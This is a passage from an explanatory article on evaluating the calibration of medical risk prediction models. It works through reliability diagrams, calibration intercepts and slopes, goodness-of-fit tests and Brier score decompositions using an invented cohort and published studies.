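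The flat stretch from 8% to 45% is in effect a bin, but the outcomes, rather than the analyst, determined its boundaries. Dimitriadis and colleagues use this curve as the reliability diagram and call the method CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. With CORP, the spike in the Niamey diagram disappeared. For another set of forecasts there, from the European weather center, CORP put forecasts between 17% and 38% into one bin, where it rained on 12.5% of days, and those from 40% to 81% into a second, where it rained on 48% of days.

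The event rates for the invented patients already rise at every step, so CORP leaves the five points unchanged and joins them with straight lines.

CORP removes the choice of bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same curve. The curve approaches the true one as the sample grows, though slowly. When nearly every patient has a different predicted risk, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many patients, compared with four times when the model predicts only a few different risks. In simulations, CORP's estimates were more accurate than those from every binning scheme tested, at all sample sizes. But the simulated forecasts were all perfectly calibrated, and Dimitriadis and colleagues did not compare CORP with loess or splines, the methods that medical researchers would otherwise use.

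The ends of the curve are unreliable in small samples. If the patient with the highest predicted risk has the event, the curve ends at 100%, whatever happened to patients with slightly lower predicted risks. If the patients with the lowest predicted risks have no events, the curve starts at 0%.

It is usually reasonable to assume that the curve rises, since if a model ranks patients at all well, events should be more common among patients with higher predicted risks. The assumption can fail, for example if doctors treat the highest-risk patients so intensively that those patients have fewer events than patients at medium risk. CORP would then average the two groups into a long flat stretch. The same algorithm can also correct a model's predictions, and *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proved that the calibration error of the corrected predictions shrinks toward zero as the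 sample grows.

### Showing the uncertainty

A curve can leave the diagonal by chance, so the diagram needs to show how far chance could move it. Consistency bands and confidence bands both show this, but they are based on different assumptions.

A consistency band surrounds the diagonal. To draw it, researchers assume that the predicted risks are right, simulate new outcomes for the same patients many times, and redraw the curve each time. The band covers the middle 90% of those curves. If the invented model were calibrated, the 20 patients with a predicted risk of 70% would have between 11 and 17 events in most simulations. They had 12, so their point lies inside the band. The 400 patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have between about 13 and 27 events. They had 12, so their point falls just below the band. The other three points also fall below it.

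A confidence band around the estimated curve shows which true event rates are compatible with the data. For patients with a predicted risk of 70%, the 90% interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the prediction could be accurate or nearly twice the true rate. For patients with a predicted risk of 5%, the interval runs from 1.7% to 4.8%.

In a 2023 follow-up to the CORP paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands by default, because these show directly whether chance alone could explain the gap between the curve and the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues regard a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool for assessing calibration. Confidence bands seem the better choice for small clinical studies, because a wide confidence band shows how large the calibration error could be. A curve inside a wide consistency band is easy to mistake for proof of good calibration.

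Most confidence bands are pointwise, meaning each interval has the stated confidence only at its own predicted risk, so a 90% band will often miss the true curve somewhere. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) constructed a band that covers the entire curve at once, assuming only that outcomes are independent and the curve rises. If the curve rises, the event rate in any group of patients with higher predicted risks puts an upper limit on the rate at a given point, and the rate in any group with lower predicted risks puts a lower limit on it. The method calculates these limits for every run of neighboring patients, keeps the tightest, and corrects for the number of comparisons. The band is conservative. In simulations with a rising curve, nominal 95% bands covered the truth more than 99.8% of the time. The band is therefore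 narrow enough to use only with at least 5,000 patients.

They applied the method to three models that predict low birth weight, using records of 3.9 million American births in 2017 and setting aside a million for validation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients into bins and tests whether predicted and observed events agree, rejected all three models with p-values near zero. But the band showed that one of them was very well calibrated. The band for that model contained the diagonal everywhere, and at a predicted risk of 5% it put the true risk between 4.6% and 6.7%. For the second model, which treated weeks of gestation as a simple linear term, the upper and lower limits crossed at predicted risks between 0.1% and 2.7%. This can happen when the true risk falls as the predicted risk rises, so it serves as a test of the assumption that the true risk never does. The third model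 was miscalibrated below 10%, where predictions probably matter most to doctors.

Like the intervals for the O/E ratio, nearly all these bands assume that patients are independent. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that standard loess and spline curves ignore clustering by hospital and that there is no commonly accepted way to draw curves that account for it. CORP produces its confidence bands for isotonic curves by resampling. Theorists have shown that resampling is inconsistent for isotonic regression, but in simulations the bands covered the true curve about as often as they should.

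A histogram of predicted risks should accompany the curve, usually along the bottom of the plot. Without one, a reader may assume that a curve running from 5% to 70% is equally well supported throughout. For the invented patients, the histogram would show that 90% have predicted risks of 20% or less. Van Calster and colleagues consider it essential to show the distribution separately for patients with and without the event, because this also shows how well the model separates the two groups.

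### Adding up the errors

Cumulative difference plots use neither bins nor smoothing. Researchers order the patients from lowest to highest predicted risk and keep a running total of observed events minus predicted events. For the invented patients, the total is −8 after those with a predicted risk of 5%, because 12 events occurred and the model predicted 20. It then falls to −20, −36, −44 and −46.

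The plot shows this total, divided by the number of patients, against the number of patients counted so far. A calibrated model gives a roughly flat line. The slope between two points equals the average error for the patients between them. The 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an event rate of 12%, so the total falls by 16 over this group, a slope of −8 percentage points.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that slopes are easy to read precisely and that these cumulative plots should probably become the standard. The 2023 CORP follow-up accepts that the plots have mathematical advantages but objects that cumulative quantities are not intuitive. This objection is convincing for a medical audience, because a doctor can read "predicted 20%, observed 12%" directly off a reliability diagram but has to work it out from a slope.

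The running total is more useful as the basis for a test. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, noted that if a model is moderately calibrated, a suitably scaled version of it behaves like Brownian motion, a random path whose properties mathematicians know well. They used this to build a test in two parts. The first looks at where the path ends:

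z = (events − predicted events) / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all patients)

For the invented patients, this is −46/√101.4 = −4.6, which confirms that the predicted risks are too high on average. The second part measures how far the path strays from a straight line, or bridge, between its start and end. A large distance means that the error changes with predicted risk, for example from underestimation to overestimation. At the ends of the five groups, the invented patients' path is never more than 0.1 from the bridge, well below the distance of about 1.36 needed for significance at the 5% level. The model overestimates risk to a similar degree throughout. The two parts are independent in large samples, so their p-values can be combined, and here the combined value is below 0.001.

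The second part can detect errors that the first misses. Sadatsafavi and Petkau built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one on 17,796 patients from outside the United States and the other on only 500 of them, and tested both on 23,034 American patients. The large-sample model passed (p = 0.27). The small-sample model failed (p < 0.001), even though its mean error was only 0.1 percentage points. Its path rose up to a predicted risk of 23% and then fell. The model underestimated risk by an average of 0.4 points below 23% and overestimated it by 8.6 points above, the usual pattern for an overfitted model.

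In simulations, the p-values were accurate once there were about 40 to 72 events, depending on the event rate. That may still be too few to detect a clinically important error. Van Calster and colleagues are wary of calibration tests in general, since small studies can miss large errors and very large studies can flag trivial ones. Sadatsafavi and Petkau also warn against using the p-value as a verdict, and recommend the test as a supplement to the usual plots. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict how much a patient would benefit from treatment.

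### Small samples and large ones

For a clinical study with one or two hundred events, a loess or spline curve with a confidence band is the most sensible choice. Smoothing makes better use of scarce data than splitting patients into ten groups, and it avoids the jumps to 0% and 100% at the ends of an isotonic curve. Researchers should stop the curve where there are few patients. For the invented patients, the curve would end at 40%, and the 20 patients at 70% would appear as a separate point with its interval. With only 10 events, no method will give a readable curve, and it is better to report the ratio of observed to expected events with its confidence interval.

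CORP is more attractive when a study has many thousands of patients and plenty of events. Its steps shrink, the band for the whole curve narrows, and the flat stretches shorten as the data allow. A loess curve with a span of 0.75 still uses three quarters of the patients at every point, however large the study, so it can smooth away a real bend among the low-risk patients. If most patients have low predicted risks, even a large study needs a second panel that magnifies that range, as Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues provided for birth weight predictions below 10%.

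## Measuring whether risks are too high, too low or too extreme

A reliability diagram shows a model's errors across the range of predicted risks, but researchers comparing several models or hospitals also want numbers. They usually use the calibration intercept and slope, which define weak calibration. The intercept measures the overall level of the predicted risks and the slope measures their spread. Each comes from a separate logistic regression.

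### The intercept and the slope

The regression for the intercept can move all the predicted risks up or down together but can't change how far apart they are:

logit(probability of the event) = a + 1 × logit(predicted risk)

An offset is a term whose coefficient is set in advance, here to 1. Fitting the regression by maximum likelihood gives the value of the intercept a that makes the corrected risks add up to the observed number of events. The 1,000 invented patients had 90 events, but their predicted risks add up to 136, so the intercept is −0.53 (95% interval −0.76 to −0.30).

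Adding −0.53 on the logit scale multiplies every patient's odds by e^−0.53, or 0.59. For a predicted risk of 20%, this lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.147, a risk of 12.8%, which is close to the 12% event rate in that group. The intercept is therefore negative when the model overestimates risk and positive when it underestimates it.

The regression for the slope estimates both numbers from the data:

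logit(probability of the event) = a′ + b × logit(predicted risk)

The corrected risks must again add up to the number of events, and the remaining errors must have no linear trend with the logit of the predicted risk. For the invented patients, the slope b is 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26), so the spread of the predicted risks is about right.

In terms of odds, the error is similar across the risk groups, even though the gap between predicted risk and event rate grows from 2 percentage points in the lowest group to 10 in the highest.

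| Predicted risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 3% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 60% |
| Predicted odds | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 2.333 |
| Observed odds | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.429 | 1.500 |
| Observed ÷ predicted odds | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a′ is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of 19%, and those with a predicted risk of 95% have an actual risk of 81%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together.

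### Different numbers under the same name

The intercept of the second regression, a′, is the corrected logit for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, because that risk has a logit of 0. Papers often report a′ as the calibration intercept, but it is a different quantity. For the invented patients, a′ is −0.48 and the calibration intercept is −0.53. The two are close because the slope is close to 1.

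The two intercepts can differ widely when the slope is far from 1. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 1% and 100 with a predicted risk of 39%, the model predicted the right number of events, so the calibration intercept is 0. But the second regression, with its slope of 0.33, has an intercept of −0.70. This means that a predicted risk of 50% should be about 33%, but none of these patients had a predicted risk near 50%. It does not mean that the model overestimates risk on average.

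Liang, May and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Discrimination* that their intercept comes from the second regression. They tested models that use CT scans to distinguish clear-cell kidney cancer from other types. The model with the highest AUROC, 0.83, had an intercept of 0.02 and a slope of 0.52. Because the slope is so far from 1, the near-zero intercept doesn't show whether the average predicted risk was right. The test set had only 60 patients, so the 95% intervals were wide, from −0.89 to 0.72 for the intercept and from 0.34 to 0.93 for the slope.

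Other papers interpret the intercept less carefully. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits the second regression and interprets a negative intercept as overall overprediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also treats this intercept as a measure of the overall level, but reverses the sign, so that a positive value means overconfidence. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, reverses the sign too. The reversal is wrong because a positive intercept raises the predicted risks, so they must have been too low.

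"Calibration slope" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use the term for the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the reliability diagram, as *X-CAL* (2021) describes. For the invented patients, a line weighted by the number of patients in each group has a slope of 0.80. A reader who mistook this for the logistic slope would conclude that the predictions are too extreme.

### ADNEX in 894 women

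The ovarian tumor model ADNEX is an example of how to interpret these numbers together. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it in 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumor.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 1 |
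| Observed/expected events | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 | 1 |

ADNEX predicted about 353 cancers, but 434 occurred. The calibration slope was close to 1, and its interval included 1, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right.

The O/E ratio and the intercept both measure this shortfall, but the intercept makes it look larger. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by 2.2, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 20% and one of 50% to 69%. Predicted risks of 99% or very close to 0 hardly change, and most women with benign tumors had risks very close to 0. The risks in between therefore have to rise a lot to account for the 81 missing cancers. Van Calster and colleagues consider the O/E ratio easier to interpret, and using it also avoids confusion over which intercept is being reported.

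The smooth curve in the reliability diagram lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so ADNEX underestimated risk over nearly the whole range. The intercept and slope alone could not have shown this.

Most validations of ADNEX have been smaller. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a meta-analysis, covered 47 studies with a median of 261 patients. In a study of that size with a similar mix of patients, the interval for the slope would be about 0.73 to 1.13, which is too wide to tell a good spread of predicted risks from serious overfitting.

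### A bent curve with perfect numbers

A model can be weakly calibrated even when its calibration curve bends, and the errors in its predicted risks can be large. Suppose the invented patients had the same predicted risks but different outcomes.

| Predicted risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 300 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Events predicted | 20 | 30 | 40 | 32 | 14 |
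| Events observed | 28 | 30 | 24 | 36 | 18 |
| Event rate | 7% | 10% | 12% | 45% | 90% |
| Position of the curve | 2 points above the diagonal | on the diagonal | 8 points below | 5 points above | 20 points above |

The model predicted 136 events and 136 occurred, so the intercept is exactly 0. The slope is 1.00, yet the curve starts above the diagonal, dips well below it at 20%, and ends far above it. The regressions don't detect the bend because the extra events at both ends balance the shortfall in the middle.

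An ordinary logistic regression model automatically has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in its development data, so these two numbers can't show whether the calibration curve bends there. They are still worth reporting for new patients, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only these two when a dataset is too small for a useful curve.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

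Many medical papers instead report a p-value from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether the gaps in a grouped reliability diagram are larger than chance would produce. Researchers sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups, usually ten of equal size, and calculate

statistic = sum over groups of (observed events − expected events)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of patients in a group and p their average predicted risk. The denominator is the variance that chance alone would give the number of events. If the model is calibrated, each term therefore averages about 1.

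The five groups of invented patients, with their original outcomes, contribute 3.4, 5.3, 8.0, 3.3 and 1.0, for a total of 21. Researchers compare the total with a chi-squared distribution, which here has 5 degrees of freedom, one per group. The p-value is 0.0008, which is strong evidence of miscalibration.

The degrees of freedom depend on whether researchers test the model on its development data or on new patients. In the development data, the model has already been fitted to the outcomes, and researchers conventionally subtract 2 from the number of groups. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes this as a simplification based on simulation rather than theory. In external validation, the degrees of freedom equal the number of groups. If researchers subtract 2 anyway, a statistic of 16 from ten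 groups gives a p-value of 0.04 instead of the correct 0.10.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on sample size, as it does for any calibration test. Suppose the study had one tenth as many patients, with the same predicted risks and event rates in every group. The statistic would be one tenth as large, 2.1, and the p-value would be 0.84. The model would pass the test even though it overestimates risk by as much as before.

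Researchers often take such a result as proof of good calibration. *A risk-predictive model for invasive pulmonary aspergillosis*, a paper on a fungal lung infection, concluded that its predictions fitted well because the p-values were 0.69 in the development data and 0.70 in the validation data. But a high p-value only means that the test did not detect an error, and the example of the invented patients shows how large an undetected error can be.

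The number of groups can also change the result of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), Ebrahim fitted a model to data from 34,993 patients with diabetes to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days. The test rejected the model with ten groups (p = 0.041) but not with 20 or more (p between 0.10 and 0.50).

Van Calster and colleagues call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated in their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies. One of their objections is that neither the statistic nor the p-value shows the direction or size of the error. If the invented patients had 46 more events than predicted instead of 46 fewer, with the same gap in each group, the statistic would still be 21. Their 2019 paper also criticized the artificial grouping and the test's low power, so it often misses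 real errors. Ebrahim and El-Kotory think the test remains popular largely because it comes with standard software.

### Tests that look for particular errors

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test loses power because it allows for a separate error in every group, while real errors usually follow a simpler pattern. In the five groups of invented patients, the gaps between observed and predicted events, each divided by its standard deviation, are −1.8, −2.3, −2.8, −1.8 and −1.0. A single value shared by all five groups accounts for 19 of the 21 points in the statistic.

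The Cox test checks for two kinds of error by testing whether the second regression has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For the invented patients, its statistic is 23 on 2 degrees of freedom, and its p-value is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0008 for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. But the Cox test can't detect the bent curve, where its p-value is almost 1, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gives a statistic of 16 and a p-value of 0.007.

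The GiViTI calibration belt, named after an Italian network of intensive care researchers, extends the Cox regression by adding powers of the logit, such as its square and cube, so that the fitted curve can bend. Finazzi, Poole and colleagues proposed it in *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes* (2011) because they considered the Hosmer–Lemeshow and Cox tests uninformative about the miscalibration itself. The method tests whether the curve differs from the diagonal and draws confidence bands around the curve, usually at 80% and 95%. Where a band excludes the diagonal, its position shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk.

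Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared about 25 tests on simulated development data. They recommended five, including GiViTI, because these rarely rejected correct models and often detected wrong ones. All five were consistently more powerful than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. But when they examined a real model of low birth weight, nearly every test failed to detect that it lacked important interactions between predictors.

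EDGE, which Ebrahim introduced in 2026, keeps the Hosmer–Lemeshow groups but tests for a few smooth patterns in the gaps between observed and predicted risks. In external validation, these patterns are a constant error, a tilt, a bend and a double bend. The test then has 4 degrees of freedom regardless of the number of groups, so using more groups doesn't reduce its power. For the diabetes model, it rejected calibration with every number of groups from 10 to 2,000.

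Grouping also gives some protection against data-entry errors. If someone types a patient's blood test result with the wrong sign or a misplaced decimal point, the model may predict a risk near 0% or 100% that the outcome then contradicts. A few such records can make some tests reject a sound model. EDGE groups each one with many correct records, which limits its influence. Ebrahim simulated external validations in which 10 of every 1,000 records had a reversed predictor value. At a nominal rate of 5%, EDGE with ten groups rejected correct models 8% of the time, compared with 16% for the Cox test and 35% for GiViTI.

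With clean data, the three tests had an average power of between 41% and 42% in that study, compared with 34% for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The results were similar in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*. When the average error was 1 percentage point, the three tests detected it 40% to 42% of the time, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detected it 35% of the time.

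EDGE has weaknesses too. In one simulated design, where the calibration curve crossed the diagonal twice, EDGE detected the error in only 37 of 500 datasets, while a test that smooths the errors across patients with similar predictor values detected it in 496. Ebrahim also developed EDGE and wrote the software used in these comparisons, so independent studies would be valuable. For now, the GiViTI belt seems the best choice for most external validations, because it can detect a bend in the calibration curve and shows where the errors are. EDGE is a useful check when the predictor data may contain mistakes.

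Even the more powerful Cox test can miss the error when the sample is small. With one tenth of the invented patients, its p-value is 0.31. A confidence interval is more informative. The calibration intercept would still be −0.53, with a 95% interval from about −1.26 to 0.20, so the predicted odds could be anywhere from more than three times too high to slightly too low. The smaller study therefore can't show that the model is well calibrated.

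The diabetes model shows the opposite problem. When Ebrahim tested it on another 34,994 patients, the slope was 0.85 and the Cox test rejected calibration (p = 0.001). But the average gap between the predicted risks and a smooth calibration curve was only 0.7 percentage points. In the highest-risk tenth of patients, the model predicted that 16.9% would be readmitted, and 15.2% were. Whether that difference should matter to a hospital depends on what it does for high-risk patients.

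## What the Brier score does and does not show

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and what happened to that patient:

Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all patients

Here p is the predicted risk, and y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.64 if the event occurs and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's original 1950 formula added the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so it gives twice this value.

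For the 1,000 invented patients, with their original 90 events, the squared errors add up to 74.2, so the Brier score is 0.0742. This score looks close to the ideal of 0, even though the model predicted 136 events.

### Why the true risk scores best

Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p. The squared error is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected score is

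q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The prediction affects only the first term, which is 0 when p equals q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model gives the true probability.

The average absolute error, |p − y|, lacks this property. For any true risk below 50%, a prediction of 0% gives the lowest expected error. Among the invented patients, predicting 0% for everyone gives an average absolute error of 0.09, compared with 0.176 for the original model and 0.143 for the corrected risks of 3%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 60%, which match the event rates exactly.

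By the same formula, a prediction that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares this with the effect of the true risk itself. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it perfectly both times, the expected score worsens by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16.

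The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which may not suit a doctor. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.10 and a prediction of 25% has one of 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the prediction that the event can't happen ranks above the overestimate. The logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss, is also strictly proper but ranks these two predictions the other way. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is infinite if an event occurs after a prediction of 0%.

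### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from everything else. Take a group of patients who share a predicted risk p_k and have an event rate o_k. The algebra above, with o_k in place of q, gives their average squared error:

(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

The first term is the group's calibration error and the second is the variance of its outcomes. In the whole sample, with event rate ō, the outcomes have variance ō(1 − ō). This equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' event rates. Replacing the within-group variance by the difference gives

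Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = average of (p_k − o_k)²
- resolution = average of (o_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The averages weight each group by its number of patients. Despite its name, a low reliability term is good.

| Predicted risk | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 300 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Event rate | 3% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 60% | 9% |
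| Share of reliability term | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| Share of resolution term | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | 0.0052 | 0.0106 |

The uncertainty term is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819, so the full calculation is

0.0029 − 0.0106 + 0.0819 = 0.0742

Resolution measures how far the model separates patients into groups with different event rates. The 100 patients with predicted risks of 40% and 70% account for 82% of the resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the event rate, so no model can change it.

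The original model predicted 50% more events than occurred. Correcting the predicted risk in every group would remove the reliability term but lower the Brier score by only 4%, to 0.0713.

### Low scores at low event rates

Most of the Brier score of 0.0742 comes from the variance of the outcomes. A null model, which predicts the 9% event rate for everyone, scores 0.0819, and predicting 0% for everyone scores 0.09. Even with all the model's risks divided by 100, as in the earlier example, the score would be just below 0.09.

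A low Brier score means less when the event is rarer. At an event rate of 1%, the null model, which predicts a 1% risk for every patient, scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A model that predicts 2% for every patient, twice the true average, scores 0.0100. The 2024 preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives 0.09 as the null score at an event rate of 1%, but that is the value for 10%.

When models are scored on different sets of patients, the better-calibrated model can also have the worse Brier score. In the earlier example of a bent calibration curve, the predicted risks were the same as in the original example, but 136 events occurred. Its reliability term is slightly better than the original (0.0024 versus 0.0029), but its Brier score is much worse (0.098 versus 0.0742) because the higher event rate raises the uncertainty term to 0.118.

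The scaled Brier score allows for the event rate by comparing the model with the null model:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score / null model's Brier score)

For the invented patients, the scaled Brier score is 1 − 0.0742/0.0819, or about 0.094. A value of 0 means no improvement on the null model, and a negative value means the model did worse. The score equals R², the share of variance explained, computed from the squared errors.

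A scaled Brier score of 1 requires a prediction of 100% for every patient who has the event and 0% for everyone else. Perfect calibration in all five groups would give a scaled score of 0.13, so 0.094 is a better result than it may seem on a scale that ends at 1. Hoessly regards an unscaled score of 0, which is equivalent to a scaled score of 1, as more likely to indicate overfitting or a mistake than a perfect model.

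Scaling the Brier score doesn't make scores from different populations comparable either. Hoessly simulated two populations with an event rate of 50%. In one, true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and predictions with errors of up to 20 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, true risks lay closer to 50%, and perfect predictions scored 0.200. The scaled scores are about 0.28 for the flawed predictions and 0.20 for the perfect ones.

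Chance can give even a perfect model a negative scaled Brier score. In Hoessly's simulations of 300 patients with true risks from 0% to 20%, perfect predictions scored worse than the null model 6% of the time. The null model has an unfair advantage, since it uses the test patients' event rate, which nobody knows in advance. Because the scaled score depends on this observed rate, it is also only approximately proper in small samples, although Van Calster and colleagues list it as strictly proper.

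### When every patient has a different risk

Murphy's formula groups patients who have identical predicted risks. If every patient has a different predicted risk, each group contains one person and has an event rate of 0 or 1. The reliability term then equals the entire Brier score, and the resolution and uncertainty terms cancel. The formula still holds, but it no longer separates calibration from the rest of the score.

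Binning the patients makes the terms informative again, but they no longer add up to the Brier score. Ten equal-count bins, for example, would put the invented patients with predictions of 40% and 70% in one bin. The reliability term happens to stay at 0.0029, but resolution falls from 0.0106 to 0.0092, so the total becomes 0.0756 instead of 0.0742. This difference is about half the size of the reliability term, and it arises because the binned terms do not count the model's correct ranking of patients within the bin.

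Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid bins by using the isotonic curve from their CORP reliability diagram. They calculate three Brier scores on the same patients: one for the original predictions, one after replacing each prediction with the height of the curve at that prediction, and one for the null model.

- miscalibration = original score − score from the curve
- discrimination = null score − score from the curve
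- uncertainty = null score

Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the original Brier score, because the other two scores cancel. When the groups' event rates rise with predicted risk, as they do for the invented patients, the three parts equal those in Murphy's decomposition.

The 86 rain forecasts for Niamey show how the split can distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination. The European weather center's forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from predicting the average frequency of rain every day. Their discrimination term was 0.044, better than that of two of the three competing methods, but their miscalibration term was 0.066. If recalibrated to these same days, they would have scored 0.200, better than those two methods even if those were also recalibrated.

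The miscalibration term can never be negative. The curves that isotonic regression can fit include the diagonal, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The isotonic curve therefore fits at least as well as the original predictions on the same data, even if those predictions are exactly right. Because chance can only raise the term from 0, its average is above 0 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

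Murphy's reliability term has the same bias, which is easy to calculate. If the five predicted risks in the table were all correct, the event rates would still miss them by chance, and the squared misses would average

sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over the five groups / number of patients

A perfectly calibrated model would have, on average, a miscalibration term of 0.00075 when tested on 1,000 patients and 0.0075 when tested on 100. The value for 100 patients is more than twice the 0.0029 of the miscalibrated model tested on 1,000. In the Niamey data, the two best-calibrated methods had miscalibration terms of 0.017 and 0.018, and chance could explain much of both.

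### Errors that recalibration leaves behind

A low reliability term doesn't show that the model has used its predictors well. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the expected score in a way that brings this out:

expected Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

S is the predicted risk, C is the event rate among all patients with that predicted risk, and Q is the event rate among patients with the same values of every predictor. The first term is miscalibration. The second, called grouping loss, arises when a model gives the same predicted risk to patients with different values of Q. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model used the predictors perfectly.

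In the earlier example, the corrected model gave a 12% risk to 200 patients, half of them young with an event rate of 4% and half old with an event rate of 20%. The grouping loss is 0.08² = 0.0064 for each of these patients, or 0.0013 averaged over all 1,000 patients. Separating the young patients from the old would improve the corrected model's Brier score from 0.0713 to 0.0700. This is nearly half the gain from correcting the calibration of all five groups, and no reliability diagram of the whole sample would show it.

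Recalibration can remove only the first term, miscalibration. Reducing the second, grouping loss, requires a model that makes better use of its predictors, and reducing the third requires new predictors. A moderately calibrated model, as described earlier, has no miscalibration, and a strongly calibrated one has no grouping loss either.

The grouping loss is hard to estimate in real patients because Q is unknown outside a simulation. Researchers have to substitute the predictions of a second, more flexible model, and that model's errors affect the estimate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* instead extends Murphy's older decomposition to problems with many labels and gives a version that uses an isotonic curve in place of bins.

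### A calibration measure in name only

Van Calster and colleagues class the Brier score as a measure of overall performance, which combines calibration and discrimination. Medical papers, however, often list it as a measure of calibration, as do some textbooks and guides. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* tells clinicians that it "measures overall calibration" and that lower values mean better calibration, but adds that the score also reflects how much risk varies between patients and that it measures calibration poorly when outcomes are rare.

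The Brier score can be the same for predictions that are too high on average and predictions that are right on average. In one of Hoessly's simulations, adding 10 percentage points to every true risk made the predictions almost 10 points too high on average and gave a median Brier score of 0.176. Randomly adding 10 points for half the patients and subtracting 10 for the rest gave the same score, although those predictions were right on average.

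Elay and Güven (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, concluded that their model had "acceptable calibration (Brier score: 0.186)". They tested it on 176 patients, of whom 68% died, and correctly noted that a null model would score about 0.22. The 15% improvement shows that the predictions carried some information about who would die, but it doesn't show that the predicted risks were right.

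The model's Brier score of 0.186 may partly reflect miscalibration. Its AUROC was 0.83. If the model's underlying scores followed bell curves of equal width in patients who died and patients who survived, a well-calibrated model with that AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.16 or less. The sample is so small, however, that chance could also explain the gap. The paper's calibration plot is better evidence, but each of its ten points represents only about 18 patients.

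Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used the Brier score to quantify calibration in *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*. They built five models to predict worsening kidney disease after the removal of a kidney and tested them on 320 patients from other hospitals. The scores ranged from 0.252 to 0.306. The event rate was 45.6%, so predicting that rate for every patient would have scored 0.248, better than all five models.

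That comparison is somewhat harsh, because the event rate at the hospital that supplied the development data was only 23.7%. Predicting 23.7% for every new patient would have given a score of 0.296, and four of the five models did better. The preferred model's score worsened from 0.156 in internal validation to 0.255 at the other hospitals, but about two thirds of the change came from the higher event rate.

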